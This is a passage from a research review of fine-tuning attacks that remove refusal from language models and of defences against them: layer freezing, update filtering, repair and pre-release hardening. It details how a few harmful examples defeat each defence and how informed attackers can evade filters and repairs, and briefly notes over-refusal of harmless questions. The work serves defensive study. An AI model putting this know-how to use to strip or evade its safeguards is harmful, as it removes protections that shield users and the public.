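3. Both models receive that token. The researchers again copy the original model's state at the chosen layer into the attacked model, which chooses another token.
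4. This continues until the answer ends, and a pattern match checks whether it is a refusal.

The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer.

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved up through the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of 0–5%, layer 15 gave 77–91%, and layer 18 gave 90–93%. After fine-tuning on a hundred examples, the average recovery depth across the six models ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the layers. It was always deeper than after fine-tuning on the smallest number of examples that removed refusal.

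Inserting another model's state could also disrupt the attacked model so badly that it refused for no good reason. To check, Lee and colleagues copied states from the original model's runs on other prompts. These are the refusal rates in Llama:

| Source of the copied state | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harmful request | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
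| Another harmful request | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| Harmless request | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

States from harmless requests restored almost no refusals, so disruption doesn't explain the recovery. In the middle layers, states from other harmful requests restored about half of the refusals, which suggests that some of what the patch restores is specific to the request. By layer 27, a state from any harmful request worked about as well as the correct one, probably because it already encoded the next word of a refusal.

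### Freezing up to the recovery depth

If the original state at layer 17 is enough to restore refusal, freezing layers 0 to 17 should preserve both that state and refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing each model from the bottom up to its recovery depth and repeating the attack with a hundred harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Same number frozen at top |
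|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Freezing the lower layers preserved almost no refusals in any model. These runs used LoRA, but full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result.

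The frozen region was slightly too small in a few runs. Without freezing, the recovery depth was 18 in one of the three OLMo-2-7B runs, just above the frozen layers, and 40 in some of the Yi runs. This can't explain the result for Llama. Its recovery depth averaged about 17 in the first set of runs and was 15 in every run of the set used for comparison with freezing, and the frozen region included both depths.

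The control also shows that fine-tuning can remove Llama's refusal by changing either of at least two sets of layers that don't overlap. Freezing the top eighteen layers left only layers 0 to 13 trainable, and freezing the bottom eighteen left only layers 18 to 31. Fine-tuning removed refusal in both cases. The same is true of the other five models. Protecting refusal by freezing whole layers would therefore require preventing its removal through either set.

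### Where the damage goes

To find out how the attack had succeeded with the lower layers frozen, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the resulting models. In Llama, they tried five sizes of frozen region:

| Frozen layers | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| none | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

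Some of this movement is automatic. The frozen layers are identical in the original and attacked models, so patching them changes nothing. The recovery depth therefore has to lie above them, but this doesn't determine how far above. Freezing layers 0 to 5 didn't move the recovery depth. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it up by twelve or thirteen layers, and patching the unfrozen layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals.

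Llama was the only model in which the recovery depth jumped far towards the output. In the other models, the new recovery depth was two to four layers above the frozen region, except in Qwen2.5-14B, where it was four to nine layers above. In OLMo-2-7B it hardly moved: it was 18 in all three runs, compared with 15, 15 and 18 without freezing. Across the models, fine-tuning can still remove refusal when the recovery site is frozen.

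Patching in the opposite direction also gives evidence for the new locations. Lee and colleagues took states from the version of Tulu that was attacked with its lower layers frozen and copied them into the original Tulu. The original model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 88–90% when they patched layer 16, to 28–47% at layer 17, and to 12–25% at layer 18. Layer 17 was also where copying the original state into the attacked model had restored refusal.

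### Why patching doesn't predict the effect of freezing

When the lower layers are frozen, the upper layers receive exactly the state that patching would have given them. The difference is in how training has changed the upper layers:

| Model | State entering the upper layers | Upper layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | original | refuses |
| Attacked, nothing frozen | altered | trained with altered states | complies |
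| Attacked, then patched | original | trained with altered states | refuses |
| Attacked, lower layers frozen | original | trained with original states | complies |

When a fine-tuning attack can update every layer, much of the change that removes refusal happens in the lower layers, so the upper layers don't have to override the original state. If the lower layers are frozen, they still produce that state, and training keeps changing the upper layers until they override it.

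The same thing happens in the toy model, which refuses when b·a·h − t is above zero. A single gradient step ended refusal at about a = 0.65, b = 1.82 and t = 1.18. Restoring the original early signal a·h raises the score to 1.82 − 1.18 = 0.64 and the model refuses again, so the early signal is a recovery site. But if we freeze a and repeat the attack, training can lower b from 2 to 1.5 and raise t from 1 to 1.5. The score is then zero, so the model stops refusing even though the early signal never changed.

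In this example, b and t each have to move by 0.5 instead of 0.18 to make up for the frozen weight. Something similar happened when Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama's layers. The total size of the update fell to 55% of the unrestricted update's, while the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%.

The size of the update also doesn't predict the recovery depth well. Lee and colleagues measured the layer below which three-quarters of the update's squared size lay. When they increased the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100, this layer moved up in all four models they measured, but the average recovery depth stayed the same. They tested only eight layers per model, so they could have missed a shift of a layer or two in recovery depth, but the two measures don't have to move together. The recovery depth also didn't match the last layer where the original model added to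 its refusal direction. That layer was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in the other two.

### When freezing helps

Freezing worked much better against very small attacks. Lee and colleagues compared the refusal rates after fewer harmful examples, choosing a number for each model that was enough to remove most refusals when nothing was frozen:

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Same number frozen at top |
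|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu, freezing the lower layers protected refusal clearly better than freezing the same number at the top, so the location mattered. In Yi, freezing forty layers at either end worked almost equally well. OLMo-2-13B isn't in the table because five or ten fine-tuning examples did not remove its refusals even with nothing frozen. Llama's defence held at ten examples but had failed by twenty-five.

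Freezing the region could help a company whose customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on a hundred examples, five of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. The model refused 74–92% of harmful requests when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, compared with 0–10% when nothing was frozen. With those layers frozen, it still learned most of the task. Its average loss on the task's reference answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when nothing was frozen.

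With fifteen harmful examples among the hundred, refusal fell to 8–14% despite the freezing, and with thirty-five it fell to 0–4%. The number of harmful examples may matter more than their percentage, since five were also tolerable when there was no other data. If so, 5% contamination would be much more dangerous in a dataset of 10,000 examples, which would contain 500 harmful ones.

Even when freezing failed to preserve refusals, it made the answers less harmful. After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, Llama Guard rated 89–95% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe with nothing frozen, but only 23–63% with the lower layers frozen. The improvement was much smaller in Llama, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent. Counting only refusals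 therefore makes the defence look somewhat worse than it is.

Lee and colleagues also froze almost the entire model, leaving only the last one or two layers trainable. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples still cut refusal to between 0% and 13% in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. Refusal stayed higher in the OLMo models. OLMo-2-7B refused 33–50% of requests with two trainable layers and 66–73% with one, while OLMo-2-13B refused 71–78% with two and 90–96% with one. Qwen seldom refused, but Llama Guard rated no more than 3% of its answers unsafe.

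Leaving the bottom layers trainable was more dangerous. When only the lowest four layers were trainable, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and Llama Guard rated 50–95% of the answers unsafe. Freezing a band of middle layers cannot prevent this, however accurately researchers locate the band. When only the top four layers were trainable, most refusals disappeared in five of the models, but in Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen no more than 28% of the answers were unsafe. In these three models, freezing all but the top layers therefore limits harmful answers better than it preserves refusals.

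### What would count as a defensible site

A defensible site has to withstand every attack that leaves it unchanged, including attacks by people who know what is frozen, whereas a recovery site concerns only one past attack. No experiment can test every attack, so the evidence should cover different kinds and amounts of harmful data. Lee and colleagues used one harmful dataset, supervised fine-tuning and at most a hundred examples. Their tests were enough to show that freezing up to the recovery depth fails, but passing them would be only moderate evidence that a defence works.

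Freezing every weight would protect refusal but make fine-tuning impossible, so the defence must also leave the model able to learn the customer's task. It should not make the model refuse harmless requests either. A control that freezes the same number of weights elsewhere shows whether the location matters or whether the defence works only because fewer weights are trained.

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a safety region: changing or freezing it should affect safety, removing it should leave other abilities intact, and searches with different sets of harmful requests should find the same region. Removing weights, rescaling them and freezing them during harmful fine-tuning all count as evidence under the first criterion, but only freezing directly tests a defence. The third criterion matters for finding a region, but a freeze that protects refusal would be useful even if no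 search had identified the frozen weights.

The strongest evidence in these experiments that freezing can protect refusal comes from OLMo-2-13B with every layer frozen except the last. It refused 90–96% of harmful requests after the attack, and Llama Guard rated none of its answers unsafe in any of the three runs. But the model still refused 58–96% when every layer except the first was frozen, so part of the protection probably comes from training only one layer, whichever it is. Lee and colleagues tested how well a model learns from ordinary fine-tuning only with about half of Llama frozen, so it is unknown whether a customer could teach the model anything useful by training one layer.

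## Filtering, repairing or resisting a harmful update

A defender can leave every weight trainable and deal with the update itself, instead of freezing a region. Filtering removes the part of an update that looks harmful, during fine-tuning or just after it. Repair tries to restore refusal in a damaged model. Resistance tries to prepare a model before fine-tuning so that its refusal survives. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use any of the three. Only resistance can help once outsiders have the weights, because someone who wants a harmful model won't filter the update or repair the model.

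### Filtering by output direction

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the alignment update shows which directions are safe. For each weight matrix, let V be that alignment update and ΔW a customer's update. The method computes

projected update = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

which keeps only what ΔW writes along V's output patterns. In layers where the projected and original updates point in clearly different directions, it uses the projected one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that updates cause unsafe behaviour by departing from V's directions.

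If V is square and has full rank, the exact formula returns ΔW unchanged, because V's output patterns cover every direction. Post-training updates often have nearly full rank, so the filter would remove almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues mostly use the same shortcut as *AsFT*, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which both filters and shrinks an update. They report that the exact version also worked, so either V lacked many directions in the layers they changed or numerical error in the inversion affected the result.

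Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0%. The filtered model's harmfulness and general chat scores were also almost identical to the original model's, as we would expect if Safe LoRA had cancelled nearly the whole update. Fine-tuning on the same harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries is a better test, because Safe LoRA has to preserve the gain in summarisation. In that test, it lowered attack success from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summarisation score, which fine-tuning had raised from 34% to 50.7%, fell only to 49.8%.

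Lee and colleagues tested whether projection does more than shrink the update. They built a similar filter for Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with multiplying each matrix's update by a constant that made it the same size as the filtered update. The table gives refusal rates at the strongest filter setting. Both informed attackers knew about a different defence, which removes an update's top two directions.

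| Treatment | Length of update left | Attack on attention and MLP blocks | Attack on attention blocks | First informed attacker | Second informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Equal shrinking | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Projection clearly beat equal shrinking against the two ordinary attacks, so the choice of direction mattered. The ties against the informed attackers are less informative. Their updates were less than half as large as the ordinary attack's on the same blocks, and cutting a small update by about nine-tenths nearly restores the original model, which refused 96% of requests. Both treatments were so close to that rate that the comparison couldn't have shown much advantage for projection. An update designed to pass through the projection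 would be a harder test.

The filter worked only when it removed most of the update. At a weaker setting that left 28% to 79% of the update's length, refusal was at most 4% after the two ordinary attacks. The stronger setting could also remove much of a customer's useful training if it is part of the same update.

In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) instead choose directions by Fisher curvature. Their method penalises changes along the most sensitive directions during training, and they report up to 50% less loss of safe behaviour. But they define the Fisher matrix using the loss on the new task, so it measures how sensitive that task is to changes along each direction. They then check that changes along the chosen directions also damage refusal, which shows that these directions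 affect safety but not that they are specific to it.

### Filtering by input

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which filters the inputs an update responds to instead of the outputs it changes. The paper claims that harmful requests reach each layer as a limited set of activation patterns, so an update that doesn't respond to those patterns can't change how the layer processes those requests.

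The method runs several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and collects the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of X. It then finds the directions that are absent from all of these inputs, called the null space, and builds a projection P onto them. Fine-tuning can learn any low-rank update ΔW, but the model applies it only as ΔW·P. Since PX = 0,

(W + ΔW·P)X = WX

and the output for those prompts stays the same, whatever ΔW becomes.

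Suppose harmful prompts produce the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The third number is zero in both, so P keeps that number and sets the other two to zero. An update that would have added 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ to an output now adds only 3x₃. For the harmful input (1, 1, 0), the update's contribution falls from 3 to 0. For a maths problem with the input (1, 0, 2), it falls from 8 to 6, so the model can still learn. But a new harmful prompt with the input (1, 1, 0.5) still gets a contribution of 1.5, because its third number is slightly different from that of the prompts used to build P.

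The protection extends through the whole model because, if the first layer's output is unchanged, the second layer receives its original input, and so on to the last. Springer and colleagues predict that later training can curve back into the sensitive directions when a defence relies on a fixed list of them. For the prompts in X, this can't happen here, because P blocks the protected directions at every step.

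The guarantee is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, 520 prompts averaging more than eight tokens produce more input vectors than a typical layer's 4,096 dimensions, so few directions are likely to be completely absent from the inputs. A practical version therefore has to count rarely used directions as absent, which makes the equality approximate. Second, the guarantee covers only the tokens of the prompts, so it fixes the probabilities for the first token of the answer but not for the rest.

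Preserving the first token of a refusal may not be enough to prevent harmful output. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code model on harmful examples. On 32 test requests, the model still gave refusal openings a combined probability of at least 0.9, but in 22 of those cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

GuardSpace nevertheless did well in its own tests, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The table shows what percentage of the answers to new harmful prompts a moderation model flagged as unsafe.

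| Harmful share of training data | No defence | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

Safe LoRA did much worse here than in its original tests. The number of layers it filters depends on a threshold, so a different setting might have done better. But a defence that needs retuning for each dataset is hard to use when the defender doesn't know what the data contains.

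GuardSpace also freezes the components of each weight matrix that respond most strongly to harmful prompts. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, this freezing alone lowered the unsafe rate only from 56.0% to 52.0%, while the projection alone lowered it to 5.2%. Freezing whole layers identified as relevant to safety had also done little. The projection may work better because it controls how every low-rank update affects harmful prompts, whereas freezing leaves other weights that can still change in ways that remove refusal.

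GuardSpace's success is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence against separable safety subspaces, because P doesn't depend on a subspace used only for safety. It blocks every direction that the harmful prompts use, including those they share with ordinary requests. Surprisingly, this didn't reduce accuracy on the maths problems, which was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% without a defence.

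The method needs enough prompts to work well. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with about 4% to 6% with more than 220. Zhang and colleagues also got good results with prompts from several different collections. Their main experiments don't include an attacker who knows how the company built P and chooses training data to exploit its gaps.

### Protecting refusal without a location

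SafeHold, a method from Tian and colleagues, adds eight fixed safety prompts to every fine-tuning run. It trains the model to match the original's probabilities for the first token of each answer, and to write the complete refusal. Across the models and tests, this lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. Models trained this way refused an average of 2.7% of harmless requests that look dangerous. Tian and colleagues make no claim about where in the model refusal is located.

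The SafeHold comparison is also a recent test of five earlier defences. SafeHold's average attack success rate was 24.3 to 70.9 points lower than theirs. The weakest of the five was therefore only about one point better than no defence, and the strongest was about 48 points better. The tests used code models, so the ranking may differ for other models.

### Removing the strongest directions afterwards

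Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that needs only the original and damaged models. They deleted the two largest singular terms from each matrix of the harmful update. This assumes that the update undoes safety training through its own strongest directions, regardless of where safety training changed the model.

After short LoRA attacks on the attention blocks, this repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random directions never raised the refusal rate above 26%. The repaired models refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the originals, so the repair hadn't just made them refuse everything.

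However, the random control removed less of the update. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top two directions held about two-thirds of the update's energy, so deleting them also shrank the update to about 58% of its length (length is the square root of energy). In the filtering experiment, shrinking the same kind of update evenly to 17% of its length or less restored refusal to only 28–70%. Removing the top two directions kept more of the update and restored more refusal, which is good evidence that the strongest directions mattered and not just the update's size.

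But how well the repair worked depended on the attack. With the original short attack on Llama, it restored 99% of the model's initial refusal rate. When Lee and colleagues let the attack change the MLP blocks as well, this fell to 74%, and with longer training it fell to 35%. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair, and an attacker who knew about the repair could train the model so that it restored no refusals.

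These experiments used LoRA, which limits each update to a small number of directions. Full fine-tuning can use thousands, so its top two directions may account for much less of the harmful change.

A company could still use an unreliable repair if it knew when the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that examines how an update's energy is distributed over its directions, and set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. It flagged only three of fourteen failed repairs, and all three came from informed attackers. Ten of the eleven it missed came from ordinary attacks.

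Choosing how many directions to remove is also difficult. In nine runs that mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, removing four directions always restored refusal to at least 98%. Some runs needed only one or two, and the energy distribution didn't show which. With the smallest number that worked, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in the wording of their own answers, a loss that a customer would probably notice.

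### Adding safety back

*LSSF* repairs a customer's model by adding part of a "safety vector" to its weights. To get this vector, the method fine-tunes a copy of the safe model on harmful examples, then subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. It adds only the part of the vector that writes along the main output patterns for refusals. *LSSF* claims that different harmful updates damage refusal through the same low-rank subspace, so one vector can repair them all.

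In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to classify news articles, LSSF raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests in AdvBench from 4% to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds the whole safety vector raised the safe share to 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%, so selecting directions helped considerably.

This is weaker evidence that every attack uses the same subspace, because the safety vector comes from a harmful fine-tune and may work best against similar attacks. Fine-tuning can remove refusal through entirely different layers, so a fair test would build the vector from one kind of attack and use it to repair a model damaged by another.

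### Five checks for a defence

From these failures and those of layer freezing, Lee and colleagues derive five checks that a finding about location should pass before anyone bases a defence on it:

1. Tell the attacker how the defence works, then repeat the attack. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt to Safe LoRA.
2. Report the range of attacks over which the defence holds. Zhang and colleagues partly do this by varying the harmful share of the data from 0% to 20%.
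3. Test harmless requests as well. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.
4. Compare the defence with a matched control, such as shrinking the update by the same amount. Without this, a method can appear to have found the right directions when it has only undone most of the fine-tuning.
5. Give the defender something to observe that reveals when the defence has failed. The detector for top-two removal failed this check.

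How useful a filter is depends on who controls the training. A customer who can only upload data has fewer ways to evade it than someone who holds the weights, so a filter could help a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, even if it offers no protection for a downloadable model.

### Strengthening the alignment update

Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, changes the model before release. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, assume that refusal's robustness lies in the strongest directions of the alignment update. They add a multiple of those directions to the finished model:

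new weights = base weights + ΔW + α·Proj(ΔW)

where ΔW is the alignment update, Proj keeps its top few output patterns, and α sets how much to add. In the main experiment, six patterns were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety, and LoX added another 125% of the change along them. This needs no training, but adding too much makes the model write nonsense.

They aligned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B themselves, with different amounts of preference data. The persona test uses Qi and colleagues' obedient-persona examples. The last two columns give attack success rates after fine-tuning.

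| Model | Alignment examples | Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 65,600 | harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | 65,600 | Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-2 | 65,600 | Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | 65,600 | persona | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama-2 | 22,500 | Alpaca | 69% | 56% |
| Llama-2 | 22,500 | persona | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Mistral | 65,600 | Alpaca | 69% | 66% |
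| Mistral | 65,600 | persona | 36.6% | 3.3% |

LoX's gains were large in the main model but uneven elsewhere, and in one case it made the result worse. Stronger fine-tuning also reduced LoX's benefit. In longer runs on Dolly, the most helpful model with LoX had an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 60% without it. In one of the stronger runs on maths problems, LoX gave no advantage.

Perin and colleagues explain the gains by plotting attack success as the weights move in two directions. In the plot, the original aligned model sits in a narrow safe valley, and LoX moves it to a wide flat area. But attack success measures only whether the model complies, so it stays near zero well inside the safe region even if the model's internal tendency to refuse is changing quickly. The plot therefore shows that LoX moved the model further from the edge of the safe region in those two directions,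 but not that refusal became less sensitive to changes in the weights.

The three-weight toy model shows the difference. Safety training raised b from 0.2 to 2. Adding another 125% of that change raises b to 4.25 and the refusal score, b·a·h − t, from 1 to 3.25. But the larger b also makes the score more sensitive to a, so the distance along the initial gradient to the point where refusal stops grows only from 0.43 to 0.75. The gradient is also steeper, so a single step reaches that point with a slightly smaller step size, 0.168 instead of 0.177.

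### Training a model to refuse by other routes

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that removing one direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. Its method, DeepRefusal, trains the model to refuse even when that direction is randomly removed at different layers and tokens. The model can't rely on the direction during training, so it has to learn other ways to refuse.

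Removing the refusal direction from the original Llama-3-8B gave an attack success rate of 92.5%. After ordinary refusal training on the same data, the rate was still 83.5%, but after DeepRefusal it was 0.2%. Xie and colleagues recalculated the direction for each trained model, so a mere rotation of the direction would not explain the drop. DeepRefusal worked less well on Llama-2-7B, where the rate fell from 90.4% to 36.9%.

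The method had drawbacks. Llama-3's score on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.89 to 5.94, though its broad knowledge score hardly changed. At the chosen setting, the model refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests, and removing the direction more often during training raised this to 49.5%.

Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study of DeepRefusal. Their results are therefore evidence that training can make refusal depend less on one direction, but not that this refusal survives further training.

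Two other methods target fine-tuning directly. According to Lee and colleagues, representation noising removes harmful representations across all layers, while tamper-resistant training (TAR) builds safeguards that survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Representation noising is meant to leave less for an attacker to recover, but a removed ability can return. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful writing, fine-tuning largely restored the ability. They used a different removal method, so their result doesn't show whether representation noising would fail in the same way, but it is a reason to test it with longer attacks. The claim for TAR covers hundreds of steps, so its value depends on how many steps an attacker can run.

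### Harder to remove, or only slower?

Spreading refusal over more of the model should help against attacks that delete one part, but it may not help against fine-tuning, which can change every part at once.

Suppose a model refuses when the sum of one or more weights is above zero. If there is a single weight of 1, deleting it ends refusal. If there are nine weights of 1, deleting any one leaves a sum of 8, so the model still refuses. But a gradient step lowers each of the nine weights by as much as it would lower the single weight, so both models stop refusing after the same number of steps, even though the second moves three times as far in weight space.

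Refusal ends sooner if training spreads the same total strength over more weights. Nine weights of 1/9 add up to 1, but each has to fall by only 1/9, so refusal ends after a ninth as many steps. Redundancy helps against fine-tuning only if the extra parts add strength, and in this example even added strength only keeps the number of steps the same.

In real models, different training examples may affect different routes, and some routes may be slow to change because ordinary abilities depend on them. More safety training did help in Perin and colleagues' experiments. Without LoX, attacks after fine-tuning on maths problems succeeded 47% of the time against the Llama-2 model trained on 22,500 alignment examples and 11% of the time against the one trained on 65,600. Extra safety training can therefore delay the damage from fine-tuning, whether or not it spreads refusal more widely.

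Delaying the loss of refusal may be enough for a company whose customers accidentally submit a few harmful training examples, because the training run ends before refusal fails. But someone who has downloaded the weights can keep training or try another method, and none of these experiments shows a model that would still refuse after that. A different approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which limits what the model could reveal if refusal did fail.

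## Whether findings about refusal carry over to values

Most of the defences described so far aim to keep a model refusing. Developers usually want more than that, such as a model that gives sound advice, writes secure code and is honest with people who have asked for nothing harmful. A value, in this sense, is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others in many kinds of situations, including ones that training never covered. Using refusal research to locate and protect a model's values takes four premises:

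1. Safety training installs values in the model.
2. Refusal is a fair sample of those values.
3. What safety training installs has a location in the weights or activations.
4. Protecting that location protects the values.

Refusal experiments can test the premises about location and protection, but only for refusal. They rely on the untested assumptions that safety training installs values and that refusal represents them.

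### Does safety training install values?

Safety-trained models refuse nearly all of the new harmful requests that researchers try on them, so they have learned more than a list of examples. That is the best reason to think they have acquired something like a value, although a rule of refusing dangerous-sounding requests would generalise in the same way. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which such a rule would explain but valuing the avoidance of harm would not. Most of the ability to recognise harm also seems to come from pretraining, so safety training may mainly teach models to refuse requests they could already recognise as harmful.

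Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment is superficial because models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the answers they would have given after pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data. From this, they conclude that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

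The derivation treats all the data as one mixture, in which only the amount of each part matters. In real training, the data comes in sequence and recent examples count for much more, which is why ten harmful examples can outweigh thousands of earlier refusals.

To test the theory, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models in three stages and saved a copy after each. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. On safety data, though, the gap in loss for the two Llama 2 models was always under 6% and once only 0.3%. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss even if the model had to change just as much.

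In the other test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost safety faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But a safer model has more safety to lose, and training on unsafe examples pushes any model towards unsafe answers, so the result doesn't show that pretraining causes the model to revert.

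However, more alignment training doesn't always make a model revert faster. Perin and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model with more alignment training kept much more of its refusal behaviour after fine-tuning on maths problems. Guo and colleagues found the same effect from extra refusal training followed by fine-tuning on everyday instructions. Both studies used harmless fine-tuning data, which may explain why their results differ from those of the other experiments.

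Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't need a memory of pretraining. In the simplest version of their theory, a model's own answers push back against further training with a force of

rebound = −p·A + (1 − p)·B

Here p is the probability of an aligned answer, A measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are on a few wordings, and B measures the same for its other answers. If A and B are both 0.5, the force is −0.4 when p is 0.9 and +0.4 when p is 0.1, so strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easy to reverse. Narrow training data makes them even easier to reverse.

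Their experiments fit this pattern. Models trained on misaligned answers behaved well again after a few steps on harmless data. Models trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster, even when the later data was unrelated to safety. Elasticity can explain the first result too, since the model's original behaviour lies between the two extremes. But Huang and colleagues also trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until their scores were close to the starting level, and then trained them on it again. Models with more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster. The reversal had therefore left some effect of that training that the scores didn't show, and elasticity's pull towards pretraining doesn't explain it. The theory itself is less secure, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure the forces directly, and it covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

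### Dispositions from pretraining

If later training can so easily reverse what safety training adds, developers might do better to shape a model's dispositions during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

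This is good evidence that some dispositions exist before safety training starts. The edit footprint of safety training would not include them, because it contains only what changed after that training began. But surviving ordinary post-training is much easier than surviving an attack, so early dispositions may be no harder to remove on purpose than later ones.

Filtering pretraining data can limit what a model knows, by leaving out dangerous material, or it may change how the model tends to act, by leaving out examples of bad conduct. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied something close to the second aim. They pretrained a small model on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. They then aligned the model, and finally fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer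 in one narrow setting.

On the hardest task, the misaligned answer spread to about 15% of cases in other settings when the pretraining data contained only misaligned answers, and to about 7% when they made up 32.5% of the data. On the easiest task, the pretraining mix made little difference. So cleaner pretraining data can limit how far later damage spreads, at least for tasks the model hasn't learned well. The labels in this experiment were arbitrary, though, and real harmful text may work differently. Ji and colleagues also recommend cleaning pretraining data but warn that it is expensive.

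### Is refusal a fair sample?

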